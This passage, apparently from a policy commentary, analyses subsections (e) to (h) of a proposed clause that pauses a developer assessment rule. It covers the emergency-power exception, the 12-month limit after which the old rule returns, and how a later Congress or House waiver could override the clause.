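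Subsections (e) and (f) keep other protections available. The exception for imminent danger works only if another law gives officials an emergency power, since this clause creates none. Developers would object most strongly to (f), because they could face state assessment rules for a single year. But only a state that already had such a rule, or could pass one quickly, would be able to use (f).

The 12-month limit in (g) is the break-even point in the earlier example of a two-year standard and a replacement that is 50% better. After that, the old rule returns without a vote. The assessment rule therefore serves as the hammer, giving developers who dislike it a reason to help the Secretary finish the replacement. Because a badly flawed rule could also return, Congress should use this clause only for a rule that is better than nothing, and should repeal one that does more harm than good.

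A later Congress could override (h), and a House majority could waive it in the vote that brings the spending bill to the floor. The requirement to name the section would still guide judges deciding whether a vague rider had extended the pause. Under a similar provision in the Administrative Procedure Act, a later statute changes the Act's procedures only if it does so expressly.
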